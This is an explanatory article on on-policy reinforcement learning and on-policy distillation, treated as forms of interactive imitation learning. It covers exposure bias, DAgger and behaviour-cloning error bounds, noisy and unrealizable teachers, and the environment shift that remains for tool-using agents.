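# On-policy reinforcement learning and distillation as forms of interactive imitation, and the mismatch they leave for tool-using agents

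## How does a model's own output change what it sees next?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers train these models mostly on text from other sources, such as web pages, books, worked solutions and the output of other models. But when a model generates an answer, every token after the first depends partly on text the model itself produced. If that text differs from the training text, the model may predict the next token badly.

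On-policy training means training a model on its own output, with an outside signal of how good that output is. Reinforcement learning of language models usually works this way, and so does a newer technique called on-policy distillation. Researchers often explain both by comparing them to interactive imitation learning, a method from robotics in which a learner acts for itself and an expert shows what the expert would have done in the situations the learner reached.

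### The model as a policy

The terms "policy", "state" and "action" come from control theory and reinforcement learning. A policy gives a probability to each possible next action, given the state, which is the situation so far. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the partial text, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text plus the new token, with no input from outside the model between actions.

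An agent is a language model whose output can trigger tools, such as a web search or a command on a computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) uses a short example to describe how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine.

A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md. The program around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current directory, and finally the request. From this prompt the model produces some reasoning and a tool call, the shell command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The program runs the command and appends both the call and the printed contents to the prompt, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. It then queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message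 to the user instead of another tool call. If the user then objects that the diagram lacks a bike shed, as in Bolin's example, the objection and everything before it go into the next prompt.

The history is everything in the model's context when it acts. An observation is text that arrives from outside during the task, such as the printed file, an error message or the user's objection. The environment is whatever produces the observations (the tools, the systems behind them, the users). A rollout is one complete run from the prompt to the last action.

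Both the text of an action and its result stay in the history. If the model produced a command to print REDME.md, the next prompt and those after it would contain the misspelled command and an error message. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. The model's output can also replace the history when the prompt gets too long. An early version of Codex had the model summarise the conversation and then used the summary as the new history.

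Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, put the loop into symbols. Write x for the task, aₜ for the action at turn t, oₜ for the observation that follows it, and hₜ for the history (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). Then

aₜ ~ π( · | hₜ)  and  oₜ ~ Env( · | hₜ, aₜ),

where π is the policy and Env the environment. Multiplying along the run gives the probability of a whole rollout:

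P(rollout) = q(x) · π(a₁ | h₁) · Env(o₁ | h₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · Env(o₂ | h₂, a₂) · …

Here q(x) is how often task x comes up. Training the model changes only π. If rollouts are distributed differently at deployment than in training, at least one of q, π and Env must have changed.

### Recorded text and generated text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict a recorded answer token by token. At each position, the model receives the recorded tokens up to that point, even if it would have produced different ones, and training raises the probability of the next recorded token. Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

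At deployment, the actions in the history come from the model. The resulting difference in histories is policy-induced shift, because π has changed between training and use, even if q and Env have not. Text-generation researchers call this exposure bias, which *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) defines as training a predictor only on reference histories when it will condition on its own predictions at test time. Imitation-learning researchers call it covariate shift, and *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) treats the two as having the same structure.

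In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) observed that a recurrent network, the standard text generator of the time, received the true previous token in training but its own previous token when generating text. An early mistake could then lead the model into states it had never encountered in training, where it made more mistakes. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this discrepancy "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Neither group claimed to have discovered the problem, and both cited SEARN, a 2009 algorithm that already let a model use its own predictions during training.

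Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, randomly gives the model either the true previous token or its own guess at each token, and the share of guesses rises as training proceeds. On a set of captioned photographs, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from the baseline's 28.8 to 30.6. A model that received only its own guesses from the start scored 11.2.

Bengio and colleagues attributed that failure to the difficulty of learning from the near-random output of an untrained model. Ranzato and colleagues found another problem, which affects scheduled sampling at every stage. The method changes the history but still uses the next word of the reference as the target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target is the fifth word of the reference, so the model is trained to produce "walk" a second time.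 Changing the source of the histories is therefore not enough, because the training signal also has to suit the history the model actually produced. Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model finish its own sequence and used the quality score of the result as a reward. They started with a model already trained on recorded text so that its early output would not be near-random.

### The cost of one early mistake

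The damage that policy-induced shift can do depends on what happens after an error. For example, a model might run for 100 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each step as long as it has made no earlier errors.

If the model never recovers, every step after the first error is also wrong. Step t is then correct only if all steps up to t are correct, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the 100 steps, or about 37. If the model instead recovers at once, an error doesn't make the next step riskier, and the expected number of wrong steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

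On error-free histories both models have the same error rate, so a test on recorded text could not tell them apart. The gap also widens with length. Over 200 steps the first model averages about 114 wrong steps and the second 2. (Theorists express this as growth with the square of the run's length against growth in proportion to it, a result that belongs to DAgger, the standard algorithm of interactive imitation.)

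Real models fit neither assumption exactly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the pessimistic one, in which accuracy per step is a constant p and the model never corrects itself. The longest task that a model completes without error half the time then has about ln 0.5 / ln p steps, or 69 for p = 0.99. They then tested models on a deliberately easy task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers, and at each turn it looks up a word and adds its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models they tested, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below one half within 15 turns.

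To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which stayed nearly perfect when the record had no errors, got worse when it did. This directly shows that errors in the history cause further errors, separately from the effect of length.

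Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason before answering, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may support on-policy training, but Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment does not distinguish. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing a pattern towards getting the task right. Or the effect may be absent mainly because these models work out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning. The second explanation has some support, since removing earlier turns from the history also reduced the effect in models that do not think first.

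### Training on the model's own samples

Thinking Machines Lab's technical post *On-Policy Distillation* divides post-training into two kinds. On-policy training uses rollouts from the model being trained, while off-policy training, such as SFT on recorded answers, uses target outputs from another source.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is usually on-policy. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, the language model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known solution. For a software agent, the reward can be 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it fails.

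Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the older form, the student learns from a fixed set of texts, often the teacher's own. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this form as suffering from exposure bias. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the text and the teacher supplies token probabilities along it, so the student gets a training signal at every token rather than once per rollout.

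Thinking Machines Lab compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and seeing only the game's result. Off-policy distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves occur in positions a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is like playing while a teacher grades each move.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) makes the connection with robotics explicit by treating distillation as imitation learning with an interactive expert. *GRAFT* (2026), which trains models to plan sequences of tool calls, groups scheduled sampling, DAgger, on-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation together as remedies for exposure bias.

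This family resemblance leads many papers to claim that training on the model's own samples removes the mismatch between training and deployment. They argue that if the training rollouts come from π, and the deployed model is π, then the model has trained on the histories it will produce, including those that contain its own mistakes, and has had a chance to learn what to do next. Papers differ in how strongly they state the claim. Ranzato and colleagues state that their method avoids exposure bias, and Li and colleagues state that RLVR avoids the off-policy mismatch of SFT. *GRAFT* uses the weaker "mitigates", and Agarwal and colleagues write that feedback on the student's own output "helps minimize" the mismatch.

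The similar-sounding term "training-inference mismatch" refers to a different problem. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) uses it for a disagreement between two pieces of software, the engine that samples responses and the trainer that computes updates. They can disagree because of numerical differences or because the engine is still running slightly older weights. This problem arises within on-policy training, whereas exposure bias is the problem that on-policy training is meant to fix.

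### Observations from unfamiliar tools

For plain text generation, the claim is at least plausible. Once the prompt is fixed, only the model's output enters the history, so matching π is enough to make the histories match. It is not enough for an agent, because in the product formula an agent's histories also depend on q and Env, and a developer who samples from the right policy still samples in the training environment. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) similarly notes that because tools return observations, an agent's state has to include more than the text the student generated. Environment shift is a difference in tasks, tools or observations between training and deployment, regardless of which policy is acting.

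Such differences are routine. Codex users can add their own tools through MCP servers, programs that offer tools to a model over a common interface, and Bolin mentions that these servers can change their list of tools mid-conversation. Training pipelines may also narrow the range of observations on purpose. The pipeline for *AgentOmnia* (2026), a family of models for agent tasks, discards every training rollout corrupted by a passing API failure or an unexpected shutdown. This is reasonable because the outcome of such a rollout is weak evidence of how well the model acted, but it also removes the histories in which a service fails briefly and the agent has to cope.

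The two kinds of shift can also interact. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift* (2020), a study of machine translation, found that exposure bias does more harm when the source text comes from an unfamiliar domain. It concluded that methods for reducing exposure bias can make a model more robust to a new domain even when they don't improve results on familiar text. An agent that has learned to recover from its own errors may therefore also cope better with an unfamiliar tool. The argument for training a policy on its own samples doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only histories the policy can reach in the training environment, and a newly attached tool may return something that none of its rollouts contained.

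## What has interactive imitation learning proved, and under which assumptions?

The mathematical basis for training a policy on the histories it produces comes from robotics. Researchers worked out how much performance a cloned policy can lose when it acts on its own, and how much of that loss an expert can prevent by answering questions about the situations the policy reaches. Later theorists have disputed how much the expert helps, which depends largely on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and how reliable the expert is.

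### Why cloning errors can grow with the square of the length

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one). Behaviour cloning has produced a policy that disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in the expert's rollouts. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that when this policy acts alone, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

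The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action after the same history. On an expert rollout, the learner disagrees with the expert Tε times on average, so the probability of at least one disagreement is at most Tε. When the learner acts instead, it takes the expert's actions and sees the same histories until its first disagreement, so its probability of ever departing from the expert is also at most Tε. After departing, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives Tε × T = T²ε.

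With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200. The expected number of wrong steps for a model that never recovers from an error grows in the same way, and is about half the bound while errors are rare. The bound is higher because it also covers a learner whose errors all come at the start. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the learner's expected cost is (1 − εT)J + T²ε, where J is the expert's cost. A learner has this expected cost if it matches the expert with probability 1 − εT and otherwise incurs a cost of 1 at every step. No better bound can therefore hold for every task.

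### How DAgger works

Demonstrations from a good expert contain few examples of how to get back on course, because the expert seldom leaves it. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects those examples by letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would have done. Round i has five steps:

1. Mix the policies. At each step of the task, the expert chooses the action with probability βᵢ, and the current learner chooses it otherwise. Usually β₁ = 1, so that the expert acts alone in the first round.
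2. Roll out the mixture on the task and record the histories it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take after each of those histories, whoever chose the action at the time.
4. Add these pairs of history and expert action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. Refit the learner to the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning.

After N rounds, DAgger returns the learner that did best on validation rollouts. Mixing in the expert's actions during data collection is optional, but it keeps early learners, which make many mistakes, from filling the dataset with situations that a better learner would never reach. The expert's average share of the actions has to shrink towards zero over the rounds. In practice, Ross and colleagues often got their best results by letting the learner act alone from the second round.

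DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single error costs if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Call the largest such cost u. To see why it matters, imagine a series of rollouts in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. At t = 0 the expert does everything, and at t = T the learner does. Raising t by one gives the learner one more step. This changes the expected cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u, because the expert acts from there on. Adding up the T changes gives

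learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε,

where ε is now the learner's error rate on its own histories.

If the expert can undo any error within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the bound is 0.3. If an error can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. A software agent that mistypes a file name loses a turn or two, but one that deletes the only copy of a database may lose the rest of the task, because no expert advice on later steps could restore the data.

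The bound requires a low error rate on the learner's own histories, which change whenever the learner does. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by treating each round as one move in a repeated game. In each round DAgger uses one policy, and the loss is that policy's disagreement with the expert on that round's histories. Refitting to all the data amounts to choosing the policy that would have had the lowest total loss so far. Earlier work had shown that, for strongly convex losses, the average loss of this strategy approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the N policies must therefore have an error rate on its own histories close to ε_N, the error rate of that best single policy over all the rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the excess cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant.

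The ε in the cloning bound is an error rate on the expert's histories, whereas ε_N covers histories that learners produced, where the expert may be harder to imitate. ε_N may therefore be larger than ε, so the bounds do not imply that DAgger always reduces the cost by a factor of T/u.

Ross and colleagues' experiments do show large gains for DAgger over behaviour cloning. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human demonstrated steering on a track floating in space, and the learner was a linear function of a small image of the screen. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more demonstrations, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. DAgger's policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its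 demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one. DAgger's learners got stuck in the same places, but they were then trained on the expert's actions there, and they eventually travelled about 3,000 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

The gain was much smaller on a task closer to text generation, in which a model reads a handwritten word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as an input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The previous guess affected only a small part of the input, since the image of each letter stayed the same.

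DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally, although some matter far more than others. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe, which instead uses the expert's cost-to-go, the total expected cost if the learner takes a given action now and the expert finishes the task. This distinguishes harmless deviations from disastrous ones, but it requires much more information from the expert.

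### Does cloning need more data on longer tasks?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given, so it does not establish how many demonstrations a learner needs to reach that rate, or whether longer tasks require more. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that such bounds show a low error rate is enough for good imitation, but a task on which low error rates are hard to reach is not necessarily hard to imitate well.

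In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how performance depends on n, the number of recorded expert rollouts. They assumed realizability, meaning that the expert's policy belongs to Π, the set of policies the learner can represent. They also assumed that training uses log loss, as language-model training does, which penalizes each recorded action a after history h by log(1/π(a | h)).

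Adding these penalties along a rollout gives the negative logarithm of the product of all the action probabilities. That product is the only part of the rollout's probability that depends on the policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded rollouts most probable. Behaviour cloning with log loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation of a distribution over whole rollouts as well as over single actions.

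Statisticians know how fast such estimates improve. They measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²,

where the sum runs over all possible rollouts τ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no rollouts in common. If Π is finite and contains |Π| policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance between the learner's rollouts and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The length T does not appear in this formula.

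Foster and colleagues then converted the distance into a loss of performance. Let the total reward of a rollout lie between 0 and R, and suppose again that the expert is deterministic. If the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a rollout with probability p, the learner loses at most Rp on average. This probability is the same whichever of them acts, because their histories are identical until the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues showed that p is at most 4D², so the expected loss is at most 4R·D². With the formula for maximum likelihood, and a small adjustment to the probability term, this gives

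expected loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The classical derivation also uses the probability of at least one disagreement, but bounds it by Tε, which can be far too high. Suppose a learner copies the expert perfectly in 99% of 100-step rollouts and disagrees at every step in the remaining 1%. Its error rate ε is 0.01, so the bound T²ε is 100, the highest possible loss. The expected loss is actually at most 1, because only 1% of rollouts can incur a loss of up to 100.

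Whether length still matters depends on R and Π. If the reward is a single pass or fail at the end, R is 1. If one network chooses the actions at every step, as in a language model, the size of Π need not grow with T. When both conditions hold, the required number of demonstrations does not explicitly depend on T. If each step can instead earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the requirement grows in proportion to T. The classical T² returns if each step also has its own policy, because log |Π| is then proportional to T as well.

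Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this in general. In a task they constructed with two states and two candidate policies, every algorithm loses at least a constant times T/n, with or without access to the expert during training, even though the expert can recover from any error with a loss of 1. For experts that act at random, which is closer to how people usually sample from language models, the loss shrinks more slowly, with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and interaction doesn't remove that limit either.

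The old bounds still hold for a learner with a given error rate. But they don't show that cloning needs T times as much data as DAgger, although people often interpret "quadratic" versus "linear" that way.

Interaction can still help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and a simple second action can make up for any mistake in the first. A cloning algorithm has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction. In a similar example, only an interactive learner with AggreVaTe's kind of feedback succeeds quickly. Foster and colleagues describe these examples as somewhat contrived, and expect interaction to help in practice for reasons that current theory captures poorly.

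In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the student network the same architecture as the expert, so that the student could represent it. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss. On a text task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

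### Experts the learner cannot copy

Realizability is a strong assumption, because a small student may be unable to reproduce a large teacher however many examples it receives. The simplest form of cloning counts disagreements with the expert instead of using log loss. If the best policy in Π still disagrees with the expert on a share ε₀ of steps, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for this method contains the term RTε₀. With a reward at every step, this term is T²ε₀, and more data does not reduce it. They obtained a bound without the factor T for log loss, but only by using a stricter measure of the mismatch between the expert and the policy class.

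According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis of cloning to experts outside the policy class. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues also cite that paper for the suggestion that such experts explain why interactive methods do better in practice than the theory of realizable experts predicts. The human driver in the kart experiment was probably such an expert, because a linear function of a small image can hardly match a person's driving everywhere. DAgger's success there therefore doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem. But DAgger also has a minimum error, because ε_N stays high if no policy in the class can follow the expert's advice.

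The learner may also be unable to copy an expert that has more information. Sriraman and colleagues mention human demonstrators whose senses are richer than a robot's, and the Mario planner had access to the game's internal state. Suppose the expert knows which of two doors is locked, but the learner can find out only by reading a sign. The expert walks straight to the open door. Its choice looks random to the learner, so a learner that imitates it will pick a door at random without reading the sign.

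Interaction solves part of this problem. Once the learner has tried the locked door, the expert will direct it to the other one. But the expert never needs to read the sign, so it never tells the learner to read it, and no number of DAgger rounds will teach the learner to do so before choosing a door.

### Noisy experts

On-policy distillation often beats SFT even when teacher and student have the same architecture and the student could in principle copy the teacher exactly. Sriraman and colleagues explain this by supposing that the teacher sometimes makes mistakes. They write the policy that the learner can observe as

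π_η(a | h) = (1 − η) · π*(a | h) + η · ν(a | h),

where π* is the clean expert, ν is a distribution of wrong or arbitrary actions, and η is the share of noise. The learner sees only π_η, but the aim is to perform as well as π*.

In recorded rollouts, the noisy expert carries out its own mistakes, so after one mistake the rest of the rollout may take place in situations that are of little use for learning the task. If the expert errs with probability η at each step, a rollout of T steps contains no mistakes with probability (1 − η)ᵀ, which shrinks exponentially in T. If the learner acts and the expert only advises, a mistake spoils just one piece of advice, because the next history depends on the learner's action.

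Sriraman and colleagues' formal theorem for recorded rollouts assumes that the learner knows η and ν and corrects for them. For a deterministic expert, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner and the clean expert is then at most a constant times

(1 − η)^−(T+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

To reach a fixed distance, n must therefore grow as (1 − η)^−(T+2). With 5% noise, this factor is about 187 over 100 steps and about 150 billion over 500. These figures come from an upper bound. The matching worst-case example contains the factor η(1 − η)^−(T+1), which is only about 9 in the 100-step case. But at this noise level both expressions double roughly every 14 steps, so in the worst case the n that any offline method needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

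For interactive learning, Sriraman and colleagues proposed an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight on every policy in Π. In each round it acts with the weighted mixture, asks the noisy expert for an action after each history, and raises the weights of the policies that best predict the answers once the noise is taken into account. To bring the squared distance below Δ, NAIL needs a number of rounds of order

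T² · log |Π| / (Δ²(1 − η)²).

This requirement grows with the square of T instead of exponentially, but it isn't always smaller. For 5% noise and 100 steps, the factor multiplying log |Π| is about 11,000/Δ², compared with 187/Δ for recorded rollouts. If we ignore constants and set Δ to 0.1, NAIL's guarantee is better only beyond about 260 steps. A second algorithm does better when the expert is deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions. Its requirement doesn't depend on T, and at 5% noise the factor is about 1.1/Δ, even though the algorithm doesn't need η or ν as inputs.

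Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out each running total. They gave the teacher a 20% chance of replacing each total with a random digit. After the first wrong total, all its later output was random, so only about 0.3% of recorded solutions contained no error. Behaviour cloning learned fastest from a clean teacher but failed with the noisy one. The practical versions of NAIL, which use ordinary gradient training, reached perfect accuracy.

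Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher. It samples tokens from the student at random, whereas NAIL always takes the student's most probable token. Random sampling puts errors into the student's solutions, and the teacher in this experiment was designed to give useless advice after any error. For the same reason, one of the two standard versions stayed near chance even when the noise rate was zero. The experiment therefore supports asking the teacher about the student's histories, but not the idea that the teacher helps the student recover from mistakes, because NAIL succeeded by making fewer mistakes during training. A milder form of the test gave a result closer to DAgger's logic, in that a little noise in the recordings helped behaviour cloning on some shorter sums, perhaps because it showed the student situations that a perfect teacher never reaches.

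A second experiment used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. With normal sampling, the teacher solved about 60% of the problems, and every interactive method clearly beat behaviour cloning. Sriraman and colleagues suspect that the student was too small to copy the teacher, so this result may support the explanation based on unrealizable experts more than the one based on noise. For the noisy condition, they raised the teacher's sampling temperature until its answers were so random that it solved nothing. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation then failed too, while at least one version of NAIL improved on the student's initial 9%. Random text is a much cruder disturbance than occasional mistakes by a good teacher, and the experiment doesn't show how common or harmful such mistakes are in ordinary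 distillation.

### The same tasks and the same environment

All of these theorems measure the learner's performance in the environment where it trained. Foster and colleagues define a single decision process, with fixed probabilities for the starting situation and for what follows each action. The expert demonstrates, an interactive learner practises, and the final policy earns its reward in that same process. Ross and colleagues and Sriraman and colleagues also use a single process for all three. In the notation for agents, q and Env stay fixed while π changes.

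Most of the experiments trained and tested the learner under similar conditions. The DAgger experiments used the same track, Star Track, to train and test the kart-driving policy. The Mario stages were new each time, but the same generator produced them at the same difficulty. Li, Qiang and colleagues have since applied DAgger to software agents, whose tools and tasks can change much more between training and use.

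A change in the mix of tasks alone can invalidate a guarantee. Suppose one kind of task makes up 1% of the training distribution, and the policy always fails on it but succeeds on everything else. Its average loss in training is at most 0.01R. If a customer uses the agent only for that kind of task, the average loss can be R, a hundred times as much, with the same policy and tools.

Observations that never occur in training cause a different problem. Two policies in Π can choose the same actions after every history the training environment can produce, but different actions after an error message that only a newly attached tool returns. Both give the same probability to every training rollout, so the Hellinger distance between them is zero and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. DAgger cannot distinguish them either, even though the expert might know how to respond to the message,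 because it queries the expert only on histories that occur in training.

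## How closely do RLHF, RLVR and on-policy distillation match interactive imitation?

In DAgger, the histories come increasingly from the learner, but the expert provides all the action labels. RLHF, RLVR and on-policy distillation also use the learner's histories, but in their usual forms they train on the learner's own actions too, using a score to make each action more or less probable. This difference affects how much the learner can learn from a mistake.

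### Histories, labels and weights

Li and colleagues write all of these methods as one objective. In each round, training looks for the network weights θ that maximize

E[ w(h, a) · log π_θ(a | h) ] − λ · Ω(θ),  with h ~ p_h and a ~ p_a( · | h).

E is an average over the training data, with histories h drawn from the distribution p_h and action labels a drawn from p_a. The policy gives the label probability π_θ(a | h). If the action is a whole turn, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A positive weight w makes the action more probable, and a negative weight makes it less probable. Ω is an optional penalty, for example on moving too far from an earlier policy, and λ sets its strength.

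During the update, the software treats h, a and w as fixed data, even if the model has just produced them. Each round is therefore weighted supervised learning. On-policy methods then collect new data with the updated policy and repeat the process.

| Method | Source of histories | Source of action labels | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Expert or teacher | Expert or teacher | 1 |
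| DAgger | Mixture of expert and learner | Expert | 1 |
| OPD | Student | Student | log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability) |
| RLHF | Model being trained | Model being trained | Advantage based on a reward model |
| RLVR | Model being trained | Model being trained | Advantage based on a check |

An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than a baseline, such as the average result. Li and colleagues treat RLHF and RLVR as one method, reinforcement learning, because the two differ mainly in where the reward comes from.

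### One update of on-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab built its version of on-policy distillation on top of ordinary reinforcement-learning code. One update has four steps:

1. The student generates a rollout, and the software records the log-probability of every token it sampled.
2. The teacher processes the same text in a single pass, which gives the log-probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
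3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.47.

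The name for this signal, negative reverse KL, comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reverse KL after history h is

KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = Σ π_θ(a | h) · log[ π_θ(a | h) / π_T(a | h) ],

where π_T is the teacher and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. A single token's advantage is an estimate of the negative of this quantity from one sample. The estimate can be positive or negative, but the KL itself is never below zero, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

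Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the signal with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no real penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the text before it.

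### Why a discount of zero resembles DAgger

In the update above, a token's advantage depends only on how the two models' probabilities differ at that token. Reinforcement learning usually also credits an action for what happens later. Song and Zheng describe a method called γOPD that covers both options. If Δₜ is the difference in log-probabilities at token t, the advantage is

Aₜ = Δₜ + γΔₜ₊₁ + γ²Δₜ₊₂ + …

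The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, each token is penalized only for its own disagreement with the teacher. With γ = 1, the first token of a bad line of reasoning is also penalized for every later disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab chose γ = 0 because larger values did not improve performance, although it considers them more mathematically correct.

A discount of zero turns the update into a local matching problem. At each history the student samples, the update moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's, ignoring how the chosen token changes the histories that follow. DAgger's supervised step works the same way. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar comparison when they explain why their method does not backpropagate through the student's sampling, a choice that also keeps training stable and computationally efficient.

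Local matching can miss an early choice that causes later errors. Suppose the student chooses between two opening sentences with the same probabilities as the teacher, but handles the problem much worse after one of them. The local update tries to correct the later errors but leaves the choice of opening alone, because the models agree there. The full sum would shift the student towards the opening it handles better. Song and Zheng report a proof that the local gradient can give no credit to an early decision whose effect appears only later.

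Counting the whole future also has a drawback, because the sum contains many noisy terms. In the γOPD experiments that Song and Zheng describe, γ = 1 produced very large gradients and the student's output quickly lost variety. An intermediate discount worked better.

### Reverse KL and the teacher's own actions

If DAgger's expert is a language model that samples its answers, training on the expert's actions amounts to minimizing the forward KL,

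KL(π_T ‖ π_θ) = Σ π_T(a | h) · log[ π_T(a | h) / π_θ(a | h) ],

on the learner's histories. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice matters most when the student can't do that, or hasn't done so yet.

Forward KL becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often does. A small student trained to minimize it therefore spreads its probability widely, and some of it can fall on text the teacher would almost never produce. Reverse KL becomes large when the student often does something the teacher would almost never do, so a student trained to minimize it concentrates on a few of the teacher's main options and drops the rest.

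The two also differ in how quickly they teach a new action. Suppose that after some history, the teacher calls a search tool with probability 0.9 and answers directly with probability 0.1, while the student's probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999. Under forward KL, the gradient on the logit for "search" (the score the model converts into a probability) has magnitude 0.9 − 0.001, or about 0.9. Under reverse KL, the magnitude is about 0.009, or 100 times smaller, because the student's own probability of searching multiplies the gradient.

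Sampling makes this worse because the student will try the search only about once in 1,000 visits to this history. On the other visits, the update usually makes a direct answer less probable. Song and Zheng explain that this raises the logits of the unchosen tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If there are many alternatives, the search receives little of that increase. DAgger would have supplied "search" as the label nine times out of ten.

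Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts from a student already trained with supervision on the relevant material. In its account, SFT gives the student some probability of producing new tokens, and reverse KL then selects among outputs it can already produce.

### From ImitKD to current recipes

ImitKD, the earliest of these distillation methods, was closer to DAgger than the current ones. Lin and colleagues, who proposed it, described the usual method of the time, distillation on the teacher's own answers, as behaviour cloning. ImitKD instead replaces some of the recorded answers in each training batch with answers from the student. The teacher then labels every position with either its most probable token or its full distribution. Because the student starts untrained, most answers come from the dataset at first, and the student's share grows over time.

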